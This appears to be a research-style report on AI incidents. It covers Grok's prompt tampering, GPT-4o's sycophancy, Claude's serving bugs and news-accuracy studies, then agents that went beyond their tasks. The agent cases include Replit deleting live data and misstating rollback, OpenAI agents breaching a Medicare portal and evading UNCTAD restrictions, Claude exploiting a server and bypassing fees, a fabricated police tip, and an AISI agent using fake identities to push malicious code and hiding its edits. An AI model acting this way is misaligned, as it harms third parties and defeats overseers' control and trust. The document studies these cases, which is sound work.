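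Suppose a news item begins "The central bank raised interest" and the model gives "rates" a probability of 0.97 (an invented figure). If a fault removes that top candidate, the software must choose from the words that share the remaining 3%. It might pick "payments", and the model would continue the sentence from there. A fault in sampling therefore produces odd words, broken code or sentences that drift off topic.

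Large companies run many copies of a model on different kinds of chips, and serving software sends each request to one copy. A fault in this hardware or software usually affects only the requests that reach certain machines, so one user can get stray characters or an unusually poor answer while another who asks the same thing gets a good one.

Filters check the text before release. If a filter breaks, readers start to see material that the model may have been producing for months, and if it becomes too strict, ordinary items disappear. Refusals to answer similarly limit what readers see. The EBU and BBC cite NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its test questions in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers repeating false claims rose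 from 18% to 35% over the same period. NewsGuard linked the fall in refusals to the chatbots' new ability to search the web, so a change in retrieval can also affect what reaches readers.

Finally, publishing software adds a headline, a date and a logo and sends the item out. A mistake at this step can put a draft on the front page or today's date on a year-old story, even when the text itself has no errors. A phone or search engine may then rewrite the item again before the reader sees it.

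### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on Musk's social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this went on for a few hours. One off-topic reply went to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

The next day xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. According to Gizmodo, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the change bypassed the company's review process and that xAI promised further checks on employees' edits to the prompt.

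xAI offered little evidence beyond the time of the edit and a general description of it, and Gizmodo called the editor's identity a mystery. Even the time is slightly ambiguous, because xAI gave it in Pacific Standard Time when California was on daylight time. The edit was made at either 3:15 or 4:15 local time, a difference that would matter to anyone checking access records. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI also published Grok's system prompts on GitHub. This helps outsiders notice later edits but does little to establish what happened on 14 May.

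The symptoms support the explanation better. An edited system prompt would make one subject turn up in answers to unrelated questions and then stop abruptly, as happened here. eWeek reported that when a user asked about the subject, Grok replied that it had not been programmed to give answers promoting such ideas. That denial doesn't help explain the incident, because a model can generate one without any access to the history of its own settings.

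According to The Decoder, xAI also had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible for Grok questioning the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt for an incident that February.

In the second and worse case, Grok praised Hitler in posts on 8 July 2025 and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account, in which an update to code upstream of the bot went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unexpectedly added deprecated instructions, which the company no longer intended to use. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. According to Dataconomy (2025), the instructions included "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post". The second instruction could lead Grok to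 match the tone of a hateful post when replying to it.

That account is more specific than the one from May, since it gives a mechanism and some of the text. It also suggests that controls on direct edits to the prompt are not enough if other code can insert instructions.

Another possible cause was a change to Grok's public instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) notes that over the 4 July weekend xAI had told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed this line on 8 July, the same day it disabled the bot, so the timing of the episode's end doesn't show which change was responsible. The timing of its start favours the upstream update, because the public line had been in place since the weekend and the worst posts came within a day of the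 update. The two sets of instructions may also have reinforced each other.

xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. Musk's own remarks fit this awkwardly. He first said the bot had been too compliant with users, and on 12 July he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative (2025) quotes him. These claims can be reconciled if they answer different questions. The update would explain why the posts began that night. The model's training, much of it on unfiltered text from the internet, would explain why it could produce such material so readily once the instructions changed.

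Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of how the episode led to a fault in Grok 4, the next version. When users asked for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". xAI responded by adjusting the prompts.

### GPT-4o's flattery

An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model over-agreeable. Users saw the chatbot praise almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) describes reports that it supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the release to 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week,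 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's explanation concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which reward signals score the model's answers and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could favour flattery. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, including ones meant to improve the use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

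OpenAI called this an "early assessment". The dates and the effect of the rollback make it fairly certain that the update caused the behaviour, but they can't show which part of it was responsible. The company did not describe any experiment that retrained the model with one change left out at a time.

Fortune (2025) reports a different possible cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden system prompt before and after the rollback and to have found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt on Sunday night to try to fix the problem, so the two versions would have differed even if the prompt had not contributed to the flattery.

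OpenAI's pre-release tests had mostly given good results. Users in a small trial appeared to like the new model, and the company's release checks did not include a test for flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. Like the new reward signal, the trial was weak because it relied partly on whether users were pleased.

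### Claude's serving faults

In early August 2025, Claude users began complaining about poor answers. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from ordinary variation in feedback. It eventually found three faults that overlapped in time, none of which was a deliberate change to a model.

The first began on 5 August and sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how traffic was distributed made it worse. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, and the fix reached the last outside platform on 18 September.

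The second was a misconfiguration of some servers on 25 August, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An answer to an English question could contain a Thai greeting midway through, and programmers could get obvious errors in their code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. Outside platforms that offered the same models did not have the problem, which fits a fault in the servers.

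The third fault was in sampling and took longest to understand. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. That shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the chips were handling together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools changed the behaviour.

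Anthropic supported this account with code excerpts, including a short program that reproduces the third bug. Other engineers can examine the code, which makes it better evidence than a company's description alone. Readers can also compare this later account with Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log with dated entries made during the investigation. The evidence is still incomplete in places. Anthropic could not reproduce the sampling bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution, so the bug's effect on that model is only suspected.

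Anthropic's tests had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which keeps the final score high. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially unreported ones, so they could not see some of the examples they needed. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the traffic change made that day.

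### Errors without a sudden change

Apple's news summaries had no comparable turning point. The feature condensed alerts from news apps on users' phones, and in December 2024 it showed some BBC readers the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* lists other errors, including a false claim that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay and a summary that named the winner of the world darts championship before the competition had been played.

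The BBC complained in December, but Apple did not respond until January, when it promised to make the role of AI clearer. After another false summary, this time of a Washington Post alert, Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025) quotes Apple as saying it was working on improvements, but gives no technical cause. Willison (2024) understood that a small model running on the phone wrote the summaries, and he criticised the lack of human review. The errors recurred for weeks across different publishers and subjects, which suggests that the model regularly gets some headlines wrong. Nobody has published the total number of summaries, so the error rate is unknown.

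The EBU and BBC measured how often AI assistants give answers with problems. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a problem of some kind in 81%.

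The 45% figure covers other problems as well as false answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, including some that gave no source. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini raised the total considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with no more than 24% for any other assistant.

The four assistants' results on accuracy were close, between 18% and 22%. *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025) quotes the EBU's media director as saying that the failings "are not isolated incidents". Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT all named Francis as pope weeks after his death, an error that can be explained without assuming that someone had tampered with three companies' products.

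A persistent error rate can still change over time. Among answers to the BBC's questions, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round, in December 2024, to 37% in a later one. The comparison is rough because the rounds had only 362 and 237 answers, and the first included some paid versions. The figures are also a limited guide to ordinary use, because the assistants were asked to use the broadcasters' articles where possible, and the broadcasters temporarily removed technical blocks that normally keep AI systems out.

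Newer tests give different error rates because they measure different things. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on 10 false claims then circulating, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In May, the startup Forum AI published results from over 3,100 questions to four chatbots. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which can also make mistakes.

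NPR's test with NewsGuard, published in August 2026, was more encouraging. It used 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. None of these results can be compared with the EBU and BBC's 45% to show a trend. To detect a change, an operator has to ask the same system the same questions repeatedly.

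### Counting flagged items

An operator can also count unusual items in normal service. Suppose that software flags any item outside the hypothetical news service's usual range, and that it normally flags 2 items a day. One day it flags 9. If the flags are independent of one another and the underlying rate is constant, the daily count *X* follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often such events occur in a fixed period. The probability of 9 or more is

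*P*(*X* ≥ 9) = 1 − Σ e^(−2) 2^*k* / *k*!, summed from *k* = 0 to 8, ≈ 0.0002

A count of 9 or more would happen by chance about once in 11 years of daily counts. A count of 6 or more would happen about six times a year, so an alarm set that low would often waste an editor's time. A company that ran the same count separately for 200 websites would, by chance, see a count of 9 or more at one of them roughly every three weeks.

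For a single service, 9 flags are good evidence that something changed, because the calculation assumed that nothing had. But they don't show which stage was responsible. An edited prompt, a new model or a bad feed could each produce 9 flags, as could an update to the flagging software, even if the news items stayed the same.

A big news event could raise the number of flagged items even if the system has no fault. Suppose a service usually publishes 100 items a day but publishes 400 on election night. If the flag rate stays at 2%, the expected number of flags rises from 2 to 8, and the chance of 9 or more is about 40%. Dividing the number of flags by the number of items published corrects for this.

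It doesn't account for stories that produce several flags at once. If flags always came in groups of three but still averaged 2 a day, about 3% of days, or 11 a year, would have 9 or more. Editors can reduce this effect by counting each underlying story once. A big event may also raise the error rate, because some questions are harder than others. The EBU and BBC found significant problems, excluding sourcing, in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A day dominated by stories of the second kind would look bad even if the system had not changed.

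Small faults are harder to see. If a fault like Anthropic's routing error spoiled 0.8% of 100 daily items, and the software flagged every one, the average would rise from 2 flags a day to 2.8. No single day would look unusual. The increase would be large enough to notice after 30 days, when the total would be about 84 flags instead of the usual 60.

Flags also catch only what someone designed them to catch. A count of off-topic items would have risen within minutes during Grok's episode in May 2025, but it would have missed the problem with the GPT-4o update, when answers stayed on topic and were too flattering.

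## What have AI agents done outside their assigned tasks?

An AI agent takes actions as well as producing text, so when it deviates it can delete a database, submit a form or enter a server before anyone knows. A flattering answer or a wrong headline, by contrast, has no effect until somebody reads it. In most of the cases reported in 2025 and 2026, the agent was still working on its assigned task but deviated in how it carried it out.

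### Why agents deviate differently from chatbots

An agent chooses its own intermediate steps. For example, someone who asks an agent for a country's public health care spending doesn't list the websites to open or say what to do if the figures are missing. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, thinks much of what people call autonomy is agents "filling in the blanks we leave for them", according to Live Science.

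An agent with access to a terminal can run a bad command that a chatbot could only recommend. The computer checks whether the agent's account has permission for an action, but it usually cannot check whether the task calls for that action. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place orders. If both actions use the same shop account, only the agent's instructions prohibit it from ordering.

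Agents can also keep going after something blocks them, whereas a chatbot that can't answer writes a refusal or a guess and the exchange ends. A broken page, a traffic limit and a deliberate ban can produce much the same error message, so the model may treat all of them as technical problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude used outside services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that Anthropic had set those limits to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks.

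### The main cases

The evidence for the cases below varies in quality. AISI and Anthropic published their own reports. The accounts of the Meta and Medicare cases come from press reports of what the companies, a government and a user said, and the UNCTAD account comes mainly from an outside researcher's analysis.

| Case and setting | Task given | Boundary crossed | Harm found | Time until noticed | Explanation offered |
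|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025: customer use | Build a business app | Deleted live data during a freeze on changes | Data lost until the user restored it | The user found it himself | The agent had access to the live database |
| Meta's internal agent, March 2026: in-house use | Analyse a colleague's technical question | Posted its answer without approval | Engineers gained access to restricted data; Meta says nobody mishandled user data | Exposure lasted almost two hours | A person followed the advice without checking it |
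| Meta's Muse, September 2026: consumer use | Help sell a keyboard | Accepted an offer and shared an address without asking again | A sale the owner had not approved | Not reported | The owner had chosen "Always" |
| Medicare portal, 18 June 2026: internal OpenAI model | Research public health spending | Entered non-public parts of a government service | OpenAI found no evidence of access to personal records | OpenAI told Australia after 84 days | The model had trouble finding the information |
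| UNCTAD, April to June 2026: probably OpenAI agents, setting unconfirmed | Probably find trade and development statistics | Got round restrictions on a data service | None established | A researcher described it 166 days after the first request | Under review at OpenAI |
| Philadelphia police, 18 July 2026: automated test at Anthropic | Make up and perform example tasks on random web pages | Sent police an invented sighting | The tip went to spam | 72 days | The instructions did not rule out forms |
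| AISI, 25 to 28 July 2026: hacking test with safeguards off | Solve a security challenge | Acted against real people and projects | No real-world harm found | Up to three days | Persistence, a hard and sometimes faulty task, open internet access |

### Permissions and approvals

Matt Robb, a tech reviewer, was using Muse, Meta's consumer agent, to sell a keyboard. Mint reports that Muse accepted a $600 offer and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb later realised he had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, though he had expected it to keep asking him about offers. Meta said Muse had not breached its privacy controls and that it would make the permission prompt clearer. The app had also displayed a price incorrectly.

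The software applied the permission to every later offer, but Robb had meant it more narrowly. Muse complied with the setting but did not do what its owner wanted. An investigator who checked only the permission log would find a valid approval and might conclude that Muse had not deviated.

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software, often for people who don't program. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, said that the agent had deleted the live database of an app he was building, although he had explicitly ordered a freeze on changes. According to Lemkin, the agent then told him that he could not roll the database back, but he found that he could. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

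Masad's remedy changed what the agent could reach, so protecting live data would no longer depend on the model following an instruction. Futurism reports that erroneous changes by Amazon's in-house coding tool caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services in 2025. In one of the errors, the tool deleted an entire coding environment. Amazon's leaders also responded with controls outside the model, promising closer oversight of how AI-assisted changes reach the company's systems.

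In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. The agent did not change any system itself, but another employee followed its advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see large amounts of company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta rated the event SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale for security incidents.

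Futurism, drawing on reporting by The Information and The Verge, quotes a Meta spokesperson who said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson added that the thread carried a notice that the answer came from a bot, and that the engineer who acted on it could have made other checks. This explains how bad advice led to a data exposure, but not why the agent posted the advice without approval. Posting was itself an action, and it denied the first engineer the chance to catch the mistake before the answer went up. The data exposure required both the unapproved post and the unchecked use of the advice.

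### Agents that kept going after a block

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public health spending entered Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The portal holds aggregate figures on medicines and on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, while separate systems hold individual claims and payments. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" when it met blocks while looking for information.

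Accounts of how far the agent got differ. Live Science reports that it also accessed three other government systems. Infobae's *Agentes de OpenAI escanearon un sitio de la ONU* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Albanese described attempts on four government sites and success at one, where the agent wrote files to an internal server. According to Mint, OpenAI said an internal model had reached non-public parts of a service, but the company had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. That statement concerns what the model read, so it doesn't contradict Albanese's claim about written files. OpenAI then tightened isolation, internet access and monitoring for "similar evaluations", which implies that the agent was being evaluated rather than serving a customer.

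The delay may have affected what Australia could check for itself. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says that OpenAI gave notice 84 days after the breach and that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Australian investigators would have had six days to save the log entries from 18 June.

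The task was harmless. OpenAI says the model struggled to find what it was looking for, which explains why it searched further but not why it bypassed an access control. The public accounts don't include the exact instruction or the agent's reasoning, which might show whether the model had interpreted the block as a prohibition.

Agents also spent weeks trying to extract figures from UNCTADstat, the statistics site of the UN Conference on Trade and Development. Rowan H-J (2026), in *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, counted more than 16,500 automated requests made through a third-party scanning service between 13 April and 19 June 2026. That averages about 240 a day, which is modest traffic for a public website. More worryingly, Rowan H-J found that the agents changed their methods when requests failed and gradually got more data from each request.

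An agent that can't tell why a request failed may escalate its efforts to get past an obstacle that doesn't exist, and these agents sometimes misjudged the cause. Rowan H-J found that they got around a real restriction on the site's data service, but also disguised requests to get past a nonexistent filter. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* adds that after failed requests, the agents acted as if they had the wrong access key and tried other names.

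Rowan H-J calls it "highly likely" that the agents belonged to OpenAI. A page listing the exact UNCTAD addresses appeared on a public wiki shortly after two of the scans. That page and other UNCTAD-related wiki activity came from 54 internet addresses, 45 of which were also used for edits in an earlier wave of wiki activity that OpenAI has confirmed came from its agents. Some of the agents' pages carried labels containing "CHATGPT" or "OAI", but these are weak evidence because anyone can type them. The address overlap is stronger evidence, although these were cloud addresses, which different customers can use at different times.

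OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing. TechRadar thinks this implies some form of ownership, but it is not a confirmation. Infobae reports that OpenAI included the episode in a wider internal review of model behaviour in training and evaluation, which could take months. The company said most cases reviewed so far were low in severity, with little or no verifiable effect on the outside services.

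Opinions also differ on what to call the activity. The information and the access keys were public, but an agent can break a site's rules even while collecting public data. Geekweek, a Polish technology outlet, reports that there is no sign that anyone told the agents to attack the site. It cites the Stanford security lecturer Alex Stamos, who described the activity as bordering on hacking but mainly very aggressive data collection.

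Agents also used aggressive tactics similar to those in the UNCTAD case on sites belonging to the White House, several US departments and five states, according to *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), an investigation for the research laboratory Transluce. The investigators also found two simple, failed hacking attempts, one against a US Department of Education data site and the other against Library and Archives Canada. They found no case in their data where an agent reached information that was not already public.

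Anthropic's October report describes comparable behaviour by Claude. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in the university's server, exploited it to run commands there and completed the calculation. On two other occasions, Claude Mythos 5 obtained public data without paying the required fee. One of these happened while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for work, so the behaviour isn't confined to tests.

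### A false tip to the police

Some of Anthropic's other cases look more like mistakes than persistence. Search Engine Journal describes an unreleased model that submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, and that the department considered none of them.

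Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia's police. Anthropic was running an automated process in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. On 18 July 2026, one of the pages was about the murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reproduces the text the model entered in the page's form, including "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page had not described a suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

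The agent's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but they did not forbid it to submit forms in general. Whoever wrote the list seems to have been thinking of harm to accounts, money and data, and a made-up witness statement doesn't easily fit any of those categories. Submitting the statement to homicide detectives complied with most of the instructions as written, but it was plainly outside the purpose of the test.

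Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says further analysis may change its view. This is plausible, since the model's job was to invent examples. It would also mean that the model did not distinguish a form connected to a real police department from an exercise. The White House's Super Intelligence Force judged the incidents that Anthropic had disclosed more harshly. Its statement, quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, described them as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

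The tip did no known harm because it went to spam and never reached investigators. Police did not explain why it was marked as spam, so it's unclear whether a similar tip would get through. If it had reached officers, they would still have had to vet it before any follow-up. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that police found no unauthorised access to their systems. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the department on 7 October, which the police called an unacceptable delay. The company has since stopped the automated process.

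### AISI's test runs

AISI's July tests produced the most serious behaviour in the table. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models worked on hacking challenges inside simulated networks. AISI gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

One agent, running Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

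On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring because nobody had set up live monitoring for the evaluation. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

The set-up errors in some of these tasks can't be the whole cause, because AISI reports that agents also went outside the task's scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. The instructions also didn't forbid using the internet against real people or deceiving them, because AISI had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real and how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

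### Why the counts are not failure rates

The published counts do not measure a deployed agent's failure rate, which would be the number of tasks in which it deviated divided by all the tasks it performed in ordinary use. Calculating that rate would require a fixed definition of deviation and a way of finding deviations that worked about equally well across all those tasks.

AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8% of runs. The models differed greatly:

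| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall 8% therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave to each model. If it had tested only Mythos 5, the figure would have been 21%. The zero for the other models is also weak evidence of safety. If they shared the 44 runs roughly equally, each had about nine. When a test finds no events in *n* independent runs, the highest rate still compatible with that result at the usual 95% level is

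1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For nine runs this is about 28%, so a model that misbehaves in a quarter of such runs could have completed all nine without misbehaving.

Even these calculations assume that the runs were independent, but some were not, because later agents used what an earlier one had left online. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Counting each fake account or message separately raises the total but adds no evidence about how often an agent starts to misbehave. The runs also differed from ordinary use because the agents had open internet access and filters were disabled.

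After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, about one in 47,000 runs. In those incidents, the models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models had their normal safety training, but Anthropic says they ran without the filters and monitoring that it adds for the public.

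That search missed a batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a wider search found a fourth case, from January 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the size of the wider search in its title. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts. The number of known incidents rose, but the apparent rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500 because Anthropic searched a much larger pool. Neither figure includes the Philadelphia tip, which Anthropic discovered later that month and which involved no break-in.

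In its September assessment, Anthropic said such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That argument is reasonable for break-ins during hacking exercises, but it applies less well to the cases Anthropic published a month later, in which Claude submitted forms and got round fees during fairly ordinary work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, collected 44 incidents for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report, published in May 2026, assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains where the 44 came from:

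- METR took 18 from its own evaluations of models that companies had shared with it. It picked the most interesting ones after a quick review, having found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating.
- It took 24 from public documents, of which 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of these 24 happened in real use.
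- Companies taking part in the assessment shared the other 2 anonymously.

METR did not count the tasks in which nothing went wrong, so this collection can't show how often incidents happen. It is also a poor basis for ranking companies. Anthropic supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, but a company that publishes detailed reports will appear more often than one that publishes little. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

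METR (2026) scores 44 incidents in which agents deviated on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence). Both were present in 25 incidents. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

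This doesn't mean that agents can't hide their tracks, since an agent that successfully erased its logs would be less likely to enter the collection. The scoring also has a weakness, because Claude Opus 4.7 helps rate the severity of the incidents and seven of them involve Opus 4.7. METR assigns each incident to a broad tier of severity, and Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier.

METR's definition would also leave out several cases in this section, because it covers only deliberate steps by an agent that clearly go against the user's intention. The Philadelphia tip would not qualify if Anthropic is right about the transcript. Muse's sale might not qualify either, because Robb had granted the permission.

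Totals compiled from company disclosures vary for similar reasons. The opinion article in TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. Its author's tally, which includes other documented cases, is probably over 80. He points out that AI companies can see what their agents requested, but only the businesses using those agents can see what the requests did. Calculating a failure rate for deployed agents would require both sets of records, and no published count combines them.

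## How do investigators reconstruct what an agent did and why?

Investigating a single incident is also harder because AI companies and the affected organisations record different things. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies and three outside researchers published accounts, so the case is unusually well documented. The accounts largely agree on what the agents did but differ more on why.

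### The steps of an investigation

Investigators first stop the agent, because it can do more damage and change the evidence while it is running. They end its runs, revoke its passwords and access keys, and cut its network connection. This prevents them from seeing what the agent would have done next, and it can erase information held only in memory.

Investigators then preserve the exact version of the model, its settings, system prompt and tools, and the environment it ran in. A developer can replace a model within days without changing its name, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, and an investigator who tests the replacement is testing a different system. Investigators cannot explain the deviation from the preserved copy alone, but they need it for some of the later steps.

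Investigators next build a timeline from records that the agent could not edit, such as network logs and the victim's server logs. If two organisations independently recorded the same event at the same time, it is unlikely to be an error in one set of records. Investigators can use these records to establish that a file left a server, but can rarely tell from them what the agent wanted it for.

Investigators compare the timeline with the transcript, the record of one agent run. The transcript contains the agent's inputs, actions and tool results, as well as the chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts) if the developer kept it. If an action in the transcript left no trace elsewhere, it may have failed, or an outside log may be incomplete. If an action appears only in an outside log, the transcript may have a gap, or somebody else may have used the same account.

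Staff can explain things that no log contains, such as why a test had internet access or who decided to ignore an alert. But investigators need to check staff's memories against the records. After the drone crash at White Waltham, the logs proved the flight team wrong about the emergency shutdown.

In a replay, investigators run the same model again on the recorded inputs, either unaltered or with one detail changed. Suppose an agent enters a forbidden server in 30 of 50 replays with the original, broken task, but in 2 of 50 after investigators fix the task. The broken task probably contributed to the behaviour.

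A single replay proves little, because sampling makes the output partly random and one different word can lead to a different command. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of repeating its original choice at each step. The chance that it repeats every choice in a run of 500 steps is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

or less than 1%. Investigators therefore count how often the behaviour recurs and do not expect an identical run. Removing the deliberate randomness helps only partly, because results can still depend on how busy the chips are, as with Claude's sampling fault.

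The agent's environment also changes between the original run and the replay. A website may have new pages, its owner may have fixed the vulnerability the agent used, and other agents that influenced the run may be gone. Investigators can give the model the recorded tool results instead of live ones, but only until it requests something the original agent didn't, because no recorded result exists for that request.

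Finally, investigators search the training data for similar behaviour. If a model did something similar in training and received a high score for it, training becomes a plausible cause. The resemblance doesn't prove that training caused the deviation, since the behaviour in training and in deployment could both have another cause. A stronger test is to retrain the model without the suspect episodes, which can be very expensive.

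### Matching two companies' records

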